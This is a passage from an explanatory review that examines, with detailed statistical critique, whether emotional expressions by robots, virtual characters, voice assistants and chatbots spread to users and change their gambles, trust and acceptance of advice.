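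The recovery looks more convincing if one examines each character separately, as Tsai and colleagues did. In the second experiment, only Dia's smile had a statistically significant effect on happiness. The researchers suggested that something about her preserved the effect, but they found no trait that explained it. In the third experiment, only Ellie's smile had a significant effect, and Dia's had the smallest effect of the four. Differences of this size between characters can easily arise by chance in groups of 24 to 125 people.

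Two of the published p-values also don't match the other published figures. The table for the first experiment gives p < 0.001 for every character, but Ellie's smile raised happiness by only 0.78 points. Her standard deviations and group sizes imply a standard error of about 0.42, which makes p about 0.07. In the second experiment, the p-value given for Roy is 0.21, but his figures imply about 0.56. If the p-values are wrong, the averages above still hold, but the smile on its own had a clear effect with three characters, not four.

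The gap in happiness between people who saw a smile and people who saw a neutral face shrank from the first experiment to the second, mostly because the neutral-face group was happier in the second. That group's average happiness was 4.12 with the image alone and 4.77 with the story and the choice. The smile group's average changed less, falling from 5.65 to 5.31. If making a choice simply erased a caught mood, the smile group should have changed more. Perhaps the neutral face seemed cold by itself, and reading about a coworker made it seem friendlier. The experiments also used separate samples, so part of the change may come from who took part.

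Demand effects could also have produced the drop. People who see only a smiling face and then have to say how happy they feel may well guess the point of the study. The decorating story suggested a different purpose. Each participant saw only one face, which made guessing harder than it was for Matsui and Yamada's viewers. Still, the story could have reduced people's urge to give the expected answer without changing any real contagion.

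### From happiness to cooperation

Of the four smiles, only Dia's significantly changed how willing people were to help. Tsai and colleagues found that happier people were more willing, however, and fitted a line to the ratings:

willingness to help = 4.648 + 0.147 × happiness

With the image alone, the smile raised happiness by about 1.5 points, so the line predicts a rise in willingness of about 0.2 points (0.147 × 1.52). When people had a choice, they reported a happiness gain of 0.55, which predicts a rise of 0.08 points. Both estimates are rough, and both are tiny on a scale from 0 to 8. Even a change from the lowest possible happiness to the highest would raise willingness by only 1.2 points.

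Tsai and colleagues thought that the happiness gains in their first experiment should have been large enough to change behaviour, so they put the near-absence of change partly down to the weakened contagion. Judging by their own line, behaviour would probably have hardly changed anyway. They don't report how widely the ratings of willingness varied, but if they varied about as much as the happiness ratings (a standard deviation of roughly 2.5), even with 572 people the chance of detecting a difference would reach 80% only if the difference was at least about 0.6 points.

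The same reasoning makes mood an unlikely explanation for Dia's effect. Her smile raised happiness by 1.31 points, which corresponds to about 0.2 points of willingness. With 79 people, the difference in willingness had to be around 1.1 points to be statistically significant, so most of it must have come from something other than mood. People may have taken Dia's smile as a sign that she would do her share. The effect may also have been a false positive, since a study that tests four characters has almost a one in five chance of producing at least one.

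The line also looks far more accurate than it is. Tsai and colleagues report that it explains 85% of the variation, but they fitted it to averages. They averaged willingness to help among everyone who gave the same happiness rating, then drew the line through those averages. Averaging removes nearly all the differences between individuals. If the two ratings varied equally widely, a slope of 0.147 would mean that happiness explained only about 2% of the variation from person to person (0.147² ≈ 0.02).

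The slope also isn't a causal effect, because the experimenters randomly assigned only the faces. People who are generally cheerful may also be generally helpful, and some people choose high numbers on every scale. The smile itself could have made people happier and, separately, more trusting. Participants also reported their mood after saying whether they would help, so agreeing to help may have made them feel good. Each of these would make the slope too steep. Random error in a one-question happiness rating would make it too shallow, so the true effect of a caught mood could be smaller or larger than 0.2 points.

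The order of the questions also matters because a mood could affect a choice and then fade before the questionnaire. A weak mood reported afterwards would then be poor evidence of how the person felt while choosing.

### Copying a cheerful robot

Xu (2015), in *Affective Body Language of Humanoid Robots*, varied the difficulty of a task. The robot, Nao, has no movable facial features, so it expressed its mood through its body. Thirty-six students watched it point its arms up or down in a sequence, then tried to repeat the sequence from memory. Nao named each gesture in a neutral voice and told the students afterwards whether they had repeated the sequence correctly. The student with the best score would win a prize.

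Each student played two rounds of ten sequences. In one round, Nao made large, quick gestures with its head up, which earlier participants had judged to look positive. In the other, it made small, slow gestures with its head down. Half the students had easy sequences and half had hard ones.

| | Easy game | Hard game |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly | 72% | 33% |
| Players' reported mood | Followed the robot's | No clear difference |
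| Players' scores | No clear difference | Worse with the cheerful robot |

Players noticed the robot's mood equally well in both games, so those with hard sequences weren't too busy to see it. Xu treats the scores as a second sign of contagion. Psychologists have found that people in a neutral or slightly bad mood pay more attention to detail, which helps with copying, so a player who had caught the gloomy robot's mood should do better.

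The robot changed players' reported feelings only in the easy game and their scores only in the hard game. If it had affected scores by changing how players felt, both changes should have appeared in the same game.

Players got more than a quarter of the sequences wrong in the easy game, which left plenty of room for better scores. This counts against Xu's suggestion that the game was too easy for mood to make a difference. The game also gave people harder sequences after successes and easier ones after failures, which tends to even out the percentage correct and could hide a real effect on performance.

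The robot's speed, rather than its mood, is the simpler explanation for the results in the hard game. Slow gestures give players more time to take in each one, but players also have to remember the sequence for longer. One participant complained that the extra head movements were distracting. Xu accepts that the robot's moods may have changed how hard the game was, and proposes putting people in a mood first and testing their memory afterwards, to separate the effect of mood from the difficulty of the game.

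It's also unclear which feeling people caught in the easy game. The robot meant to seem negative came across as passive, but players didn't rate it as clearly unpleasant (p = 0.67). The comparison was therefore between a lively robot and a sluggish one, and players' arousal followed the robot's more closely than their valence did. Players were also waving their arms. Videos showed that some copied the robot's manner as well as its gestures, and brisk movement alone can make a person feel more energetic.

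Mental effort may explain why reported mood didn't follow the robot's in the hard game, but players also failed more often in that game. In a round of ten sequences, a typical player heard about seven times that the moves were wrong, compared with about three times in the easy game. That could spoil anyone's mood, however lively the robot. Xu raises the possibility of a *floor effect*, meaning that players already felt so low that a gloomy robot couldn't lower their mood any further. This would explain why the gloomy robot had no effect, but not why the cheerful one didn't help.

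Players rated their moods only at the end, after playing with both versions of the robot. Xu did this to avoid revealing the purpose of the study before the second round. But players had to remember how they had felt up to ten minutes earlier, and they reported less arousal for whichever robot they had met first. Someone who had spent those minutes struggling with long sequences may have remembered the difficulty better than their mood. Players could also compare the two robots when they answered, and those who had noticed the difference between them might have reported a matching difference in mood.

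Finally, each game had only 18 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. Contagion in the hard game could have been weaker, perhaps about half as strong, or it could have gone undetected. Xu doesn't report a direct test of whether the robot's effect on mood differed between the games. The experiment is a reason to suspect that demanding tasks weaken contagion, but it is far from proof.

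### Later robots with other tasks

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of easy and hard games with a larger group. *Robotic Motion Learning Framework to Promote Social Engagement* (Burns, Jeon and Park, 2018) cites the easy-game result and also used a gesture game, but it tested whether people respond better to a robot that copies them. It had 12 participants and didn't vary the game's difficulty.

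Xu tested whether contagion would occur when people didn't have to copy the robot's gestures. In one experiment, a Nao robot gave a half-hour lecture on robotics to two groups of students, 34 people in all, using lively gestures with one group and subdued gestures with the other. Students who saw the lively version reported more arousal at the break than before the lecture. By the end, their median rating had returned to its starting level, although this fall wasn't quite significant (p = 0.066). Their reported valence didn't clearly change, and both groups did equally well on the quiz questions.

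The students gave the two versions of the robot similar mood ratings, so the lively group may have caught some energy without noticing where it came from. People who watched the videos also judged the lively group happier and more alert. But each version of the robot gave only one lecture. A few talkative friends in one audience could have livened up the room, and rating the same audience minute by minute doesn't rule this out.

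In another of Xu's experiments, Nao told two short stories to 66 people. Its gestures matched the mood of the story, clashed with it, or were absent apart from random leg movements. Listeners' moods changed as the stories went on, but the gestures had no consistent effect on these changes. In one story, listeners' arousal even rose more when the gestures clashed than when they matched. Listeners estimated giving 52% of their attention to what the robot said and 26% to how it moved.

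*Co-Creating with a Robot Facilitator* (de Rooij, van den Broek and colleagues, 2024) reports the best later test. In small groups, 110 students worked on ideas for improving student health while Nao introduced the tasks and kept time. The robot used the same words with every group, but its voice, eye lights, posture and gestures were positive, neutral or negative. After each of five tasks, the students rated the robot's mood, their own mood and how well the group was working. These students had a real task, and they spent most of the session talking to one another.

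On a scale from 1 to 5, average valence was 3.92 with the positive robot and 3.79 with each of the others, a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. De Rooij and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the robot's mood was contagious and that it improved collaboration. They base this on a chain of associations: the positive robot seemed more positive, students who thought the robot seemed positive felt better themselves, and students who felt better thought their group worked together better.

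In the model, the positive robot raised students' valence by an estimated 0.23 points through its perceived mood, compared with the neutral robot. The direct effect was −0.10, which isn't distinguishable from zero, and together these give the observed difference of 0.13. The path through perceived mood is statistically significant, but its second step, from perceived mood to students' valence, is correlational because the researchers assigned the robot's behaviour, not the students' impressions of it. Students who were enjoying the session may well have seen the robot as friendlier, which would produce the same association without any contagion.

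The group ratings didn't improve with the robot's mood either. Students rated cooperation an average of 4.53 out of 5 with the negative robot, 4.43 with the positive one and 4.32 with the neutral one. Ratings this high leave little room for improvement, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from the positive robot. It does suggest that the robot had little effect on how anyone felt during a busy session with other people.

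### Load, deliberation or dilution

These results have at least three possible explanations, and they differ on when a user would be most open to a machine's mood.

The *mental load* explanation is that catching a mood takes some attention, which a demanding task uses up. Xu's hard game fits this explanation best because its players had to remember a lot but had no reasons to weigh.

Tsai and colleagues preferred the explanation that *deliberation*, or careful thinking, makes people less responsive to the feeling, drawing on research into charity advertisements. Small and Verrochi (2009), in *The Face of Need*, found that people felt sadder when they saw a victim with a sad face, and that this sadness accounted statistically for their greater sympathy. They describe the contagion as automatic, but report that deliberative thought reduced it.

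The third explanation is *dilution*. A story, a choice or a conversation with other people brings its own feelings, so the machine's expression is only a small part of what affects the user's mood. This can happen even when the task is easy. Dilution fits the groups in de Rooij's experiment and Xu's storytelling robot, whose words mattered more to listeners than its gestures. It also fits Tsai's results with neutral faces, where the story seems to have cheered people up without a smile to respond to.

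Suppose a cheerful assistant speaks to people while they do one of three things. The explanations differ on how much of its mood these people would catch, compared with people who only listen.

| Activity | Mental load | Deliberation | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising a long number | Weaker | The same or stronger | Little change |
| Weighing reasons for and against an offer | Weaker if this is hard work | Weaker | Weaker if the reasons arouse feelings |
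| Following a gripping but simple story | Little change | Little change | Weaker |

The first row separates load from deliberation most clearly. Memorising a number leaves less capacity for careful thought, so if deliberation protects people, someone doing this task should be more open to the assistant's mood. If catching a mood takes attention, the same person should be less open to it. None of the robot and character experiments compared these activities, and Tsai's second experiment could not separate the three explanations because its participants had to read a story, imagine the situation and make a choice.

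A choice can also make people suspicious. According to a research summary from the philanthropy research network ERNOP (2026), sad faces in charity advertising increased viewers' sympathy but also made them think the charity was trying to manipulate them. The two reactions cancelled out, and donations didn't change. If people distrust a smile next to a request for help, that distrust could hide the effect of a caught mood in the same way.

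Load and deliberation have opposite implications for the woman with the mining shares. If load weakens contagion, she is most open to the assistant's mood when she asks about the shares with nothing else on her mind. If deliberation weakens it, she is most open when distracted or in a hurry, and time to think would protect her. Dilution suggests that the details of the offer matter more than either, and that a bright voice will affect her most when the assistant gives her few details.

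## Do passing moods change risk-taking, trust and advice-taking?

Even if the assistant's bright voice improves the woman's mood, and the mood lasts while she thinks about the mining company, it may not change what she does with her £2,000. Researchers have studied whether moods affect decisions for about forty years, nearly always without robots, voice assistants or chatbots. They put people in a mood with a film, music or a memory, then ask them to make an unrelated decision. A well-chosen film clip probably affects people's moods much more than an assistant's tone does, so if passing moods strongly affect decisions, these experiments should show it.

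### Moods and gambles

Experiments on risk have produced contradictory results, which two meta-analyses have tried to reconcile. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022) combines 28 experiments and reports that equally pleasant or unpleasant emotions affect risky decisions differently. This partly matches Lerner and Keltner's theory that fear makes people cautious and anger makes them bold.

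*Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023) covers 114 effects from 26 articles, all on financial risks. Fear made people slightly more cautious. Happiness, sadness and anger had no effect on average, although Lerner and Keltner's theory predicts that happy and angry people will take more risk. The effects could have averaged to zero because risk-taking rose in some experiments and fell in others, as the theory of mood maintenance would suggest.

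These estimates are fragile. *20 years of emotions and risky choices in the lab* (Marini, 2022), an earlier version of the same analysis, found that sadness also made people a little more cautious. It included 109 effects, only five fewer than the later version.

*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports a far larger test, with about 7,000 people recruited online and an analysis plan written in advance. Some participants made choices about risk with money at stake, either without seeing a film or after watching clips chosen to make them feel calm, happy, afraid, sad, or a mixture of sad, angry and disgusted. A separate group only watched the clips and rated their emotions. The clips had large effects on the intended emotions, but none clearly changed how much risk people took. Risk-taking also did not differ between people who saw pleasant clips and those who saw unpleasant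 ones.

If the seven groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,000 people. A comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.125 standard deviations, so the experiment would probably have found a fairly small effect, but it could have missed one of 0.05 standard deviations.

Asking people to name a feeling can weaken its influence on what they do next, so it helps to have a separate group give the ratings. But the raters had no gamble to think about. If making a decision weakens a mood, as it may have done in Tsai's experiments with smiling characters, the people who were choosing may have felt the mood less strongly than the raters did.

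### Why small studies find effects that a large one doesn't

Chance and selective publication could produce much of the disagreement. Suppose a film changes risk-taking by 0.05 standard deviations, and many laboratories test it with 40 people in each of two groups. A difference would have to be at least 0.44 standard deviations to be statistically significant, almost nine times the true effect. About 4% of the experiments would find a significant effect in the right direction, and another 1.5% would find one in the wrong direction. Roughly a quarter of the significant results would therefore be in the wrong direction, so publishing mainly those results would make studies appear to disagree about the film's effect.

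If journals published every significant result in the predicted direction and a tenth of all other results, the average published effect would be about 0.18 standard deviations, more than three times the true effect. Combining the published studies would make this average more precise, but it would still be too high. The small effect of fear in the 2023 meta-analysis could be real, or it could result from this kind of selective publication.

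Hypothetical stakes are a less convincing explanation. The large experiment paid its participants, and people might think harder about a gamble when they can win money, rather than let a mood guide them. But Marini found that people were more susceptible to emotion when the stakes were real, and the 2022 meta-analysis found no difference between choices with and without financial consequences.

The effect of mood might still depend on the task. The 2022 meta-analysis found no clear difference between types of choice either, but 28 mostly small experiments are weak evidence about differences between tasks. Experiments with simulated markets, for example, have given conflicting results. In *Bubbling with Excitement*, people who watched upbeat chase scenes before trading a risky asset pushed its price further above its value than people who watched neutral, frightening or sad clips. In *Emotions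 and market activity*, Gotsman, Noussair and Qu found that moods produced with virtual-reality videos had no effect on prices. Traders in the same market influence one another, so each market provides only one independent result, and a few unusual markets can strongly affect an experiment's findings.

Gotsman and colleagues did find a strong relationship in the other direction, with market activity affecting how traders felt. Studies that only measure feelings and choices can therefore be misleading. A trader who is making money will be cheerful and may keep buying, even if the cheerfulness has no effect on the buying.

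The 7,000-person experiment is the best evidence on the average effect of a film-induced mood on a simple gamble, and it suggests that the effect is close to zero. But it had no separate condition for excitement, the feeling that Kaiser and Schallner's most effective sales voice conveyed and that seemed to inflate prices in *Bubbling with Excitement*.

### A horror film and a food scare

In economics, a *carryover effect* occurs when an emotion from one situation changes a decision in another. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, tested whether such effects occur with realistic material as well as with the film clips that laboratories usually use. They divided 186 students at the University of Nottingham into three groups. One watched a scene from *The Shining* in which a boy looks for his mother in an empty corridor. Another watched 1990s news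 reports about BSE, a cattle disease linked to a fatal brain disease in people who ate infected beef. The control group watched a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef.

The students then chose between lotteries and various sums of money, which showed how much each lottery was worth to them. One lottery gave a 50% chance of winning £12. The other was *ambiguous*, meaning they didn't know the chance of winning. The table compares the horror film group and the news group with the control group.

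| Film | Rise in reported fear (0–8 scale) | Value of the 50% lottery | Value of the ambiguous lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror scene | 2.19 | 16p lower | 42p lower |
| News about BSE | 0.96 | 48p lower | 59p lower |

The horror film frightened people more than twice as much as the news but had less effect on their valuations. Only the largest difference, 59p, was statistically significant (p = 0.034). With four comparisons, the chance of getting at least one result that strong by luck is about 13%, if the comparisons are independent. The experiment also couldn't rule out an effect of the horror film, because a difference had to be at least about 75p for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

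The effect of the news appeared only among men, who valued the 50% lottery 91p lower and the ambiguous one £1.18 lower than men in the control group. For women, the differences were about 10p, although their emotional reactions to the films were similar to men's, if anything stronger. Masters and colleagues found no reliable link between students' valuations and any emotion they reported after the news, including fear. The films may therefore have affected some decisions, but fear doesn't seem to explain the effect.

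The writing exercise after each film may also explain the result. Students who had seen the news described how they felt about the risk of catching a similar disease, while the control group wrote about whether their film was a good wildlife documentary. Thinking about a hidden danger for several minutes could make people warier of a lottery with hidden odds, whatever they were feeling.

### Feelings about the decision itself

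The emotion a film about coral reefs or a haunted hotel produces is incidental to a choice about a lottery, because the film has nothing to do with the lottery. Many of the feelings that influence real decisions are integral, meaning they arise from the decision itself, such as a patient's fear of an operation that a surgeon has just proposed. Ferrer and Ellis (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, compared the two kinds in eight experiments with 5,336 people. They made people afraid or angry about a threat, then asked some of them about that threat, so that the emotion was integral, and others about an unrelated threat, so that it was incidental.

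Integral emotions had larger effects than incidental ones. Incidental anger made risks seem smaller, as Lerner and Keltner had found, but integral anger made them seem larger. So a man who is furious with his bank over a data leak might worry less than usual about a mining investment, but more than usual about keeping money in the bank.

Ferrer and Ellis measured perceived risk and intentions, so their results don't show that integral emotions changed actual choices. People may also have learned something about a threat from whatever made them angry about it. The man learned from the leak that his bank is careless, and he could reasonably move his money even if he stayed calm. Such information may therefore explain part of the larger effect of integral emotion.

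The film experiments are therefore a fair guide to how users are affected by an assistant that sounds cheerful about everything, but a much poorer guide to how they are affected by one that sounds thrilled about a particular share.

### Trusting strangers and taking their advice

The reported effects of mood on trust and advice are much larger than those on gambling. In *Feeling and Believing* (2005), Dunn and Schweitzer found that making people happy or grateful increased their trust in others, while making them angry reduced it. Guilt and pride, which people usually feel about their own actions, didn't affect their trust in others. Dunn and Schweitzer concluded that an emotion is more likely to affect a judgement unrelated to its cause if it fits the kind of judgement a person is making. Anger and gratitude are usually about other people, so they can easily affect decisions about whom to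 trust.

*Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) extended this research to advice. In the study, 109 students guessed the weights of three people in photographs. They then watched a clip of less than four minutes and wrote about it or about their day. The clip showed a man being treated unfairly, a man receiving an unexpected favour from his coworkers, or fish on the Great Barrier Reef. Afterwards, the students guessed the same weights again, this time seeing another participant's supposed estimates.

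Researchers measure how much people use advice with the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance that they move from their first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the woman had planned to invest £1,000 but settled on £1,300 after the assistant recommended £2,000, the weight would be 300 / 1,000 = 0.3.

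A second experiment, with 107 people, repeated the procedure and also asked how much they trusted the adviser.

| Film | Weight of advice, first experiment | Weight of advice, second experiment | Trust in the adviser (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.18 | 2.39 |
| Neutral | 0.27 | 0.26 | 2.84 |
| Gratitude | 0.55 | 0.52 | 4.67 |

If the woman weighted advice as participants did in the first experiment, she would invest £1,170 after the anger film, £1,270 after the neutral one and £1,550 after the gratitude film. Following the advice more closely helped the participants because the advice was always within ten pounds of the true weight. In the first experiment, their final guesses were wrong by an average of 13.6 pounds after the gratitude film and 17.3 pounds after the neutral one. If the advice had been bad, the grateful participants would have made the largest mistakes.

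Trust statistically accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the gratitude and anger groups. But just before receiving the advice, people answered ten questions about how much they trusted the adviser, such as whether the adviser would repay a $40 loan. Those who had just rated the adviser as trustworthy might have felt obliged to follow the advice.

The effect on trust is also remarkably large. The gratitude film raised trust in an unknown person by 2.51 standard deviations compared with the neutral film, more than the typical difference in height between men and women. It is hard to see why a short clip would change trust in a stranger so much when similar clips didn't detectably change the gambling choices of thousands of people. A general reluctance to trust strangers may be easier to change than an attitude to risk, but probably not that much easier.

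In *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*, Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012) reported eight experiments on anxiety. It made people more likely to ask for advice and follow it, apparently because it made them less confident in their own judgement. In the first experiment, with 102 students, 90% asked for advice after watching a film of a mountaineering accident, compared with 72% after a neutral film. Those who asked gave the advice a weight of 0.55 in the anxious group and 0.39 in the neutral one. In later experiments, anxious people also failed to distinguish good advice from bad, or an adviser with a conflict of interest from one without.

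If these results are right, anger and anxiety have opposite effects on advice-taking although both are unpleasant, so the pleasantness of a feeling doesn't predict its effect. An assistant that made its users nervous could then influence them more than a cheerful one, and the added influence would be as large for bad advice as for good.

However, nobody can easily check the data behind either paper. In 2023, Harvard University put Gino on administrative leave and requested the retraction of four articles she co-authored, citing concerns about data tampering. Neither of the papers on advice was among the four. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Six of her co-authors, including Schweitzer, then set up Many Co-Authors, a website that records who collected the data for her joint studies and who still has them. Schweitzer reports there that Gino helped collect the data for both of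 the 2008 experiments, that he never had the raw data, and that he can't reproduce the results. For the 2012 paper, neither he nor Brooks has the data needed to reproduce any of the eight experiments. The website doesn't check these answers.

*Emotions in advice taking* (2014), by other researchers, reports five experiments that produced emotions and measured advice-taking in several ways. It argues that an emotion's effect depends on whether it is pleasant and whether it is directed at oneself or someone else. Pride and gratitude are both pleasant, for example, but people are proud of themselves and grateful to others. The experiments give some independent support to the idea that emotions affect advice-taking, but they don't confirm the very large effects in the 2008 paper. Confirming those would require a preregistered repeat with far more people, like the one for gambling.

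### From a film clip to a cheerful assistant

The two-link model gives a rough idea of what the gambling results mean for the woman with the mining shares. Suppose the clips in the 7,000-person experiment changed people's mood by one standard deviation, and changed their risk-taking by no more than 0.1 standard deviations. Then b, the effect of mood on the decision, is at most 0.1. If the assistant's voice raises her mood by half a standard deviation, it raises her risk-taking through mood by at most

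0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 standard deviations.

If the standard deviation of the amounts people invest is £500, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is £25, and the best guess is closer to zero. An experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a £25 difference. A mildly cheerful assistant is therefore unlikely to change a gamble noticeably through mood alone.

Ng, Lim and colleagues tested an even milder display in *The Cautious Smile*. They showed 399 people either a smiling or a neutral emoji below each of 30 choices between a lottery and a sure payment. People who saw the smile chose the sure payment about 0.6 more times in every ten choices, but this difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.07). It grew to about 0.9 and became significant after the researchers excluded 162 people whose choices were inconsistent. The emoji had no clear effect on reported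 mood, so the study gives no evidence that mood explains the difference.

The estimate's standard error is also oddly large, at 1.7 times the one for the difference between men and women. The two should be similar if the researchers randomly divided people into equal groups. The groups may have been very unequal in size, or may have differed in education or employment. If the effect is real, the smile made people more careful with their money, which a salesperson would not want.

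Film experiments are a limited guide to the effects of assistants for several reasons. One is that participants usually watch a clip or two and make their decisions within the hour, while someone may ask an assistant for advice every day. Even if the effect stayed the same size each time, it could add up, so a voice that led a customer to spend an extra 50p on each of 200 purchases a year would cost that customer £100. But people may also stop reacting to a voice that always sounds pleased.

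An average can also hide a strong effect on a few people. If a cheerful voice raised risk-taking by a full standard deviation in 5% of users and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by 0.05 standard deviations, which even the 7,000-person experiment would probably have missed. *Emotion related impulsivity and risky decision making* (2023) combined studies of people who tend to act rashly when they feel strong emotions, and found that this tendency was related to riskier decisions, especially in a gambling game with cards and in choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. But the tendency is different from a passing mood, and it isn't known how these people would react to a cheerful machine.

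Mood may also be especially unlikely to affect choices about gambles with stated odds, because a 50% chance of £12 leaves little to interpret. The woman, however, has to judge a company she knows almost nothing about, and in Forgas's theory mood has more influence on open-ended judgements like this. She also has to decide how far to trust the assistant. If the findings on gratitude hold up even partly, a feeling could affect that decision more than it affects her attitude to risk.

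Finally, a film that sets a mood ends before the decision begins and is unrelated to the adviser, whereas an assistant keeps talking while the user decides. If the conversation has made the user feel better, the user may feel some gratitude to the assistant, which is also giving the advice.

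## When a machine's tone changes agreement or choices, is mood the cause?

The film experiments did not include an assistant. Other researchers have varied the agent's own tone or expression and recorded what people agreed to, chose or trusted. Few also measured how people felt, and those who did had trouble showing that the feeling changed the decision.

### Humour that weakened an argument

Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, used a language model to rewrite short texts in different tones. In one experiment, 338 people rated their agreement with proposals, such as letting employers require vaccinations, three times: first without an argument, then with an AI-written argument in favour in a neutral tone, and finally with that argument in a formal, authoritative, casual or humorous tone. A comparison group saw the neutral version again. People who got the humorous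 version moved away from the proposals compared with those who reread the neutral one (p = 0.006).

If the jokes had cheered people up and their good mood had made them view the proposals more favourably, agreement should have risen. Okoso and colleagues suggest that the humour made the argument seem less serious and so less credible, which would be an inference rather than an effect of mood. But they didn't measure mood, and irritation at the jokes might also have lowered agreement. Some participants said the humour made the argument more engaging.

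The rewriting also changed the claims in some of the arguments. In the neutral version of an argument for cancelling student debt, graduates would be able to contribute more to the economy. The humorous version replaced this with a weaker, joking claim that the economy "might" start to look as if it had had its morning coffee.

Tone had no clear overall effect in two other experiments. In one, 292 people read AI-written advertisements for invented films and rated how much they wanted to watch them (p = 0.18). In the other, 215 people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using an AI's risk score and explanation (p = 0.95). Each group had 35 to 74 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation. In the defendant experiment, they also recorded how far each prediction moved but not in which direction, so people's ordinary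 changes of mind could have hidden the effect of a funny explanation that made everyone slightly more lenient.

Opposite reactions can also average out to near zero. Older people became keener on a film when its advertisement became formal and less keen when it became romantic.

### Voices that recommend meals and household goods

Experimenters can change a voice while keeping the words the same. Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, asked 101 people to choose the more appealing meal from each of four pairs. In each pair, 73 of them heard one meal described in an older synthetic voice and the other in a more natural voice produced by a neural network. These people tended to choose the meal described in the more natural voice.

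A separate group of 50 listeners had enjoyed the natural voices more, but they did not choose the meals, so nobody can test whether enjoyment led to the choices. The listeners also found the natural voices easier to understand. The older voice spoke 100 words a minute, compared with 150 and 180 for the two natural ones, so people may have taken in less about its meals.

The evidence for the effect is also weaker than the published p-value of 0.033 suggests. The test appears to count each of the 73 people twice, once for the meals they chose and once for the meals they turned down. Counting each person once would give a p-value of about 0.07.

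Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, varied the emotion in a voice assistant's tone. They asked 335 people to imagine shopping with the assistant, which read out reviews of six household products. Each person heard only one voice and rated how likely they were to buy each product. When the reviews were favourable, a cheerful voice was about as persuasive as a neutral one. When the reviews were unfavourable, a neutral voice put people off buying more than a sad or frustrated one did.

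Contagion doesn't easily explain this, since a listener who caught the voice's gloom should have been even less keen on the product. The result makes more sense if listeners treated tone as evidence about the speaker. Some participants said that a neutral voice sounded objective, and one suspected that an enthusiastic voice was trying to sell something. But these purchases were imaginary, and when Kaiser and Schallner gave students real money to spend, the students bought more when the voice was excited.

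Pias and colleagues also ran a mediation test and found that the perceived persuasiveness of the voice statistically accounted for an effect of tone on purchase decisions. But they measured persuasiveness by asking whether the voice was "compelling" and "convincing", apparently after people had rated the products. Someone who had just said they would buy most of the products would probably call the voice convincing. The test therefore can't show whether people bought because the voice persuaded them or called it persuasive because they had decided to buy. Pias and colleagues also didn't measure the listeners' own mood, so the test couldn't include it.

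Emotional voices differ from neutral ones in pitch and speed, which can affect choices even when they convey no emotion. In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) changed how fast a voice spoke the words "Accept" and "Decline" in requests for permission to use personal data. This shifted people's choices towards accepting. If a cheerful assistant also talks faster, an experimenter needs to compare it with a fast but unemotional voice.

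### Smiles and touches before an offer

Harjunen, Spapé and colleagues (2018), in *Persuaded by the machine*, had students play the ultimatum game in virtual reality, and analysed the choices of 56 of them. A virtual character sat across a table looking angry, neutral or happy. In some rounds it also touched the player's hand, and in some of these the player felt the touch through a glove that squeezed the hand. The character then offered the player a share of €20. The expressions varied at random and appeared before the offer, so a smile could not be a gloating response to a low offer.

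Players accepted more offers from happy and neutral characters than from angry ones. Harjunen and colleagues write in their summary that people accepted unfair offers more often if the agents smiled. But that comparison was with an angry face, and they report no advantage for a smile over a neutral face, so the result is evidence that anger lowers acceptance rather than that smiling raises it.

Anger also mattered most when the offer was good. For very unfair offers, the odds of acceptance were up to 1.6 times as high with a happy or neutral face as with an angry one, but for equal splits they were up to 4.8 times as high. A player might reject even a fair offer after catching the character's anger, or to punish a character that looked hostile, the explanation Harjunen and colleagues prefer. Players also met the same eight characters repeatedly, and may have hoped that rejecting an offer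 would get them better treatment later.

A touch that players could feel had a much smaller effect, raising acceptance of very unfair offers by about three percentage points, from roughly 20%.

Harjunen and colleagues recorded players' heartbeats but didn't ask them how they felt. Players' hearts slowed more after unfair offers than after generous ones. The characters' expressions and touches made no clear difference to this slowing, and players whose hearts slowed more were not clearly more likely to reject unfair offers. These results don't rule out mood as the explanation, because the researchers measured the slowing against the player's heartbeat in the 1.5 seconds before the offer appeared, when the player had already seen the character's face. Subtracting that baseline would have removed any lasting effect of the face on the heart.

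### Cheerful service chatbots

In *Bots with Feelings*, Han, Yin and Zhang (2022) set out to study two ways a chatbot's cheerfulness might affect customers. It might spread to them and improve their opinion of the service, or it might clash with their belief that machines have no feelings and lower that opinion. The researchers call the second route *expectation–disconfirmation*.

Three laboratory experiments supported the idea that positive emotion helps a chatbot less than a human employee because it clashes more with what customers expect from a chatbot. The strength of the clash also depended on the norms that customers apply to their relationships. Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) warns that businesses don't know a customer's expectations in advance, so a cheerful chatbot could leave the customer unhappy.

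If a cheerful chatbot gets the same ratings as a neutral one, contagion may still have occurred, with its benefit cancelled out because the cheerfulness clashed with what customers expected from a chatbot. But people in these experiments judged the quality of a service rather than deciding whether to buy something or take advice. According to McGill University's *Bots with feelings*, the experiments took place in 2019 and 2020, before most people had talked to a fluent chatbot. Customers who now expect warmth from a chatbot might find its cheerfulness less jarring, so the same tone might have a larger effect today.

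### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

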